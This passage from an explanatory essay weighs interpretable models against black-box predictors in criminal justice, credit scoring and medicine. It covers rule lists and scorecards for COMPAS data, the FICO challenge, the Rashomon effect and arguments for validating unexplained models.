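The first part is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, and the second is a penalty for length. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so corrects at least 1% of the training cases. There are too many possible lists to try one by one, but mathematical results let the program rule out large groups at once. In under a minute, it found a list for the Broward data with a guarantee that no other list built from the same conditions had a lower total.

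Rudin reports that the rule list and COMPAS have similar true and false positive rates on the Broward data. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS was right for 65% of 7,214 defendants if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 55%. The rule list therefore matches a fairly weak score, which doesn't by itself show that no black box could do better. Better evidence comes from several studies Rudin cites, which compared interpretable models with standard machine-learning methods for different types of crime and definitions of reoffending, and found them about equally accurate.

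The list's problems are also easy to see. It predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no prior offences, but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. A court might well reject that rule, and could do so without a statistician's help.

A yes-or-no prediction is awkward to combine with other information, so Rudin also presents a scorecard that gives probabilities. Four of its five items add a point, such as prior arrests or being 18 to 24 on release, and the fifth, being 40 or older, subtracts one. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk of arrest within three years, 1 means 50.0% and 2 means 73.1%. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, as a point of log-odds did in the pneumonia model. Another program, RiskSLIM, chose the items and points by balancing the fit to the data against the number of items.

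### The FICO challenge

A more public test came in 2018, when the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition on data about home-equity credit lines. Entrants were asked to predict default with a black box and then explain the model. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on these data, and an additive model that she and her colleagues entered won the FICO Recognition Prize. Because she helped to build the winning model, an independent comparison would be stronger evidence, but the result still casts some doubt on the organisers' assumption that entrants would need a black box.

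Bruce Hoadley, who had worked at FICO when it was called Fair, Isaac, made the same claim in 2001 in a comment on a paper by the statistician Leo Breiman. He wrote that Breiman could probably beat the company's best model with a random forest, but that once the company knew how well the forest performed, it could build a scorecard that beat the forest. This is a practitioner's boast and not a published experiment, but it describes a sensible use for a black box, as a target that shows developers how much accuracy their readable model is missing. Rudin recommends the same use.

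### Why many good models may include a simple one

Breiman's 2001 paper gave the name "Rashomon effect" to a common situation in which very different models predict about equally well. (In the film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.) The models that do about as well as the best one form the Rashomon set. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, define it as

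$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, h \in \mathcal{H} : \ell(h) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\ell(h^*) \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of models under consideration, $\ell(h)$ is the share of cases that model $h$ misclassifies, $h^*$ is the best model in the family and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error that people will tolerate. If the best model is wrong 35% of the time and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 35.7% of the time.

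Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when outcomes are noisy, the Rashomon effect, which Breiman described, undermines his view that accurate models usually have to be complicated. Noisy means that people with identical records can have different outcomes. Rearrest is noisy because it depends on many events that no record contains.

A simpler model loses less accuracy when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a complex model correctly identifies a group, 10% of defendants, whose chance of rearrest is 55%, and predicts rearrest for all of them. A simpler model predicts no rearrest for this group but makes the same predictions for everyone else. The complex model is wrong for 45% of the group and the simpler one for 55%, so their overall accuracy differs by only 1 percentage point. If everyone in the group were certain to be rearrested, the difference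 would be 10 points.

Noise also makes small differences in accuracy between models harder to measure. On 1,000 test cases, the standard error is about 1.5 points for an accuracy of 65% and about 0.3 points for an accuracy of 99%. Complex models are also more likely to overfit noisy data, so developers use less flexible ones, such as shallower trees. Among these, a larger share perform nearly as well as the best one.

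Finally, simple functions can often approximate complicated ones. A wavy curve usually has a smoother curve close to it, so a Rashomon set that includes everything within a certain distance of the wavy curve will include the smoother one too. A large and varied Rashomon set therefore probably contains at least one model that a person can understand.

The conclusion depends on this last step, which noise alone does not guarantee. In a noisy version of the odd-number rule from the mortality section, the risk of illness might be 60% for people with an odd number of the ten features and 40% for everyone else. The best-fitting additive model would predict a 50% risk for everyone. Medical and criminal records probably contain few patterns like this, but that is an assumption, which developers can test by fitting both kinds of model.

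A large Rashomon set also limits what people can learn from explaining one of its members, as the breast tumour rankings showed. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, found the same problem with artificial credit scores calculated from a known formula. SHAP put the two least important factors in the wrong order for two of five accurate black boxes. Choosing a readable model from the set would let people see which model they were using, but it would not necessarily reveal the right order, since the set may contain several readable models that differ.

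### Comparisons on tables of clinical data

The broadest evidence for Rudin's view in medicine is a 2019 review of 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, which found that machine learning had no advantage in AUC over ordinary logistic regression on clinical tables. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, 2025) cites this review and argues that such tables suit simpler methods because they tend to be small and noisy and to have few features with complicated interactions. Complex models also need more data. In one study that Hu cites, a random forest could need more than 20 times as many events per feature as logistic regression to perform stably.

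The review considered only AUC, and 56 of its 71 studies did not report calibration. An average of no difference can also hide tasks on which one method is clearly better. For example, boosted trees beat logistic regression at predicting hospital readmission. But the additive model did as well as the trees, so the gap came from logistic regression forcing every effect to be a straight line. Rudin makes the same point about Breiman, who judged simple models mainly by linear models and by decision trees that a 1984 program built one split at a time. Newer programs search for the best small tree as a whole, and she argues that these trees and additive models are accurate enough for most noisy problems.

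Black boxes have improved too. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on very many artificial tables, so they can make predictions for a new table without the usual fitting. One of them, TabPFN, outperformed tuned boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 cases, according to its developers' 2025 paper in *Nature*. A hospital can't use an average gain across many kinds of data to predict the gain on its own patients, but it also can't rely on a 2019 review to show that a readable model would match the newest black boxes.

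Some researchers who favour interpretable models think these models can still be less accurate than black boxes. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, write that people still often have to choose between a readable model with limited performance and a black box. Jabbar Zare and colleagues likewise say that readable models may predict less well in complex settings, and study a compromise in which rules handle the easier cases and a black box handles the rest. In one example trained on the COMPAS data, the first rule predicts no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes. Two more rules cover other groups, and a random forest makes the prediction for everyone else.

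Using readable rules for some decisions and a black box for the rest can preserve accuracy, but it creates a new kind of unfairness. In experiments on three datasets, some demographic groups got most of their decisions from the rules, while others got most of theirs from the black box. Adding a limit on this difference during training reduced it considerably, with little effect on accuracy.

### Images and free text

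Hu accepts that machine learning is clearly better for images and text. Rudin attributes this to the lack of noise in many such tasks. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a model can in principle be right every time, and extra complexity keeps improving its accuracy.

Noise only partly explains why a simple model can do as well as a complex one. The labels in the pneumonia X-ray study were also noisy, but a pixel has no fixed meaning, so simple functions of pixels approximate a good network poorly, and the last step of the Rashomon argument fails. Words in a clinical note have meanings, but these depend on context, as in "no sign of pneumonia".

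For images, Rudin proposes networks that classify by comparison with examples. During training, the network picks out parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a species of sparrow. It then classifies a new picture by adding up how closely its parts resemble the prototypes. Researchers have trained such networks to be about as accurate as the black boxes they started from, and others have applied a similar idea to mammograms. The similarities are part of the calculation that produces the prediction, whereas a heatmap is added afterwards. But an unreadable network still determines what counts as similar. A radiologist can see that the network matched two patches but not whether it matched the shape of a tumour or the brightness of the film, and heatmaps have the same problem.

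### What simplicity costs

Fitting a readable model often takes more work than fitting a black box. Finding the best short list of rules or scorecard is a hard computational problem, although current programs can solve moderate-sized ones in minutes. Someone who knows the field must also define useful features and decide what form of model users can read. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand before using RiskSLIM. Many organisations have no analysts trained in these methods, and companies have less reason to pay for the work because they cannot easily charge for each use of three rules that fit on a card.

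Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using records that went back to the 1880s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The readable models helped power engineers spot errors and false assumptions in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Her example supports using readable models during development, even if an organisation later deploys a more complicated one.

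A model can also have a simple form and still be too long to read. Rudin cites psychological evidence that people can handle about seven items at once, and notes that older programs may build trees with 200 conditions where five would do. The additive model for readmission has the same problem, with thousands of terms. In a long rule list or tree, the path for each person may still be short, so that person can check the decision even if an auditor can't take in the whole model. An additive model has no short path because every term contributes to every score.

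### Trusting a model without an explanation

Another response to misleading explanations is to do without them. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that trust should come from rigorous validation and from impact studies, which test whether using a model improves medical decisions. On this view, explanations may add little to a decision and can do harm. Clinicians find it hard not to read them as causes, so a chart that fits their expectations can strengthen a mistaken belief. They may also reject a model that predicts well because its chart conflicts with medical knowledge. The insulin and age effects in the kidney simulation show how a good prediction model could produce such a chart.

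Supporters of reliabilism, a position described in *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023), want to judge models by the same standards as other medical interventions. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Few clinicians could explain how an ultrasound scanner produces its image. If a black box has passed equally demanding tests, it seems inconsistent to reject it because nobody can follow its calculations, especially if it saves more lives than the readable alternative.

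Grote replies that a model's results in one setting transfer less reliably to others than those of a drug tested in a randomised trial. Another hospital may label its data differently, treat different patients or use different cameras, and any of these can make a model fail. He favours models that are interpretable by design, but doubts that the strict version, which allows only simple structures, is feasible in medicine. He prefers deep networks with interpretable parts, such as the mammogram system. He also points out that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well on new patients.

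The asthma case is a harder problem for the validation-first position, because a model that scored asthma as protective would have passed external validation at any hospital that also sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. An impact study could have exposed the fault, but only after doctors had started sending some of those patients home. Someone who read the asthma term could have caught the fault before the study began. A readable model still needs validation as much as a black box does, because testing on new patients reveals false effects that a reader would accept as medically reasonable, such as a chance link with potassium.

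The defence of unexplained models is also compatible with much of Rudin's argument, since both are arguments against explanations added to black boxes. The two conflict when a readable model and a black box have both passed validation and the black box is slightly better.

### Who has to prove what

Rudin would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a black box. In the version in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), nobody could use one for a decision that deeply affects people's lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Taken literally, this requirement is almost impossible to satisfy. CORELS can prove that no better rule list exists for a given set of conditions, but no program can search every kind of model that someone might find interpretable. The requirement would also need a numerical threshold for "similar", since a difference too small to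 matter for one patient may matter to a lender with a million customers.

Her weaker proposal, which a regulator could apply now, is to make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A hospital could then see whether a readable model would lose, say, 0.002 of AUC or 0.05, and decide whether to accept the loss. Developers would have to try seriously to build a good simple model, because a rival who built a better one could embarrass them.

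Rudin allows that some high-stakes task may need a complete black box, but says she has not met one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. To change her mind, a black box would presumably have to win on new data by enough to change decisions, after experienced teams had tried additive models, optimised trees and scorecards and improved the features between attempts. Beating an untuned logistic regression would not be enough. Supporters of the validation-first view would want external validation and an impact study for either kind of model, even if doctors found its formula sensible.

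One experiment could address both demands. Researchers would build the best readable model and the best black box they could for the same decision. Once both had passed validation, they would randomly assign hospitals to use one or the other, then compare patients' outcomes and the number of faulty predictions staff caught with each model.
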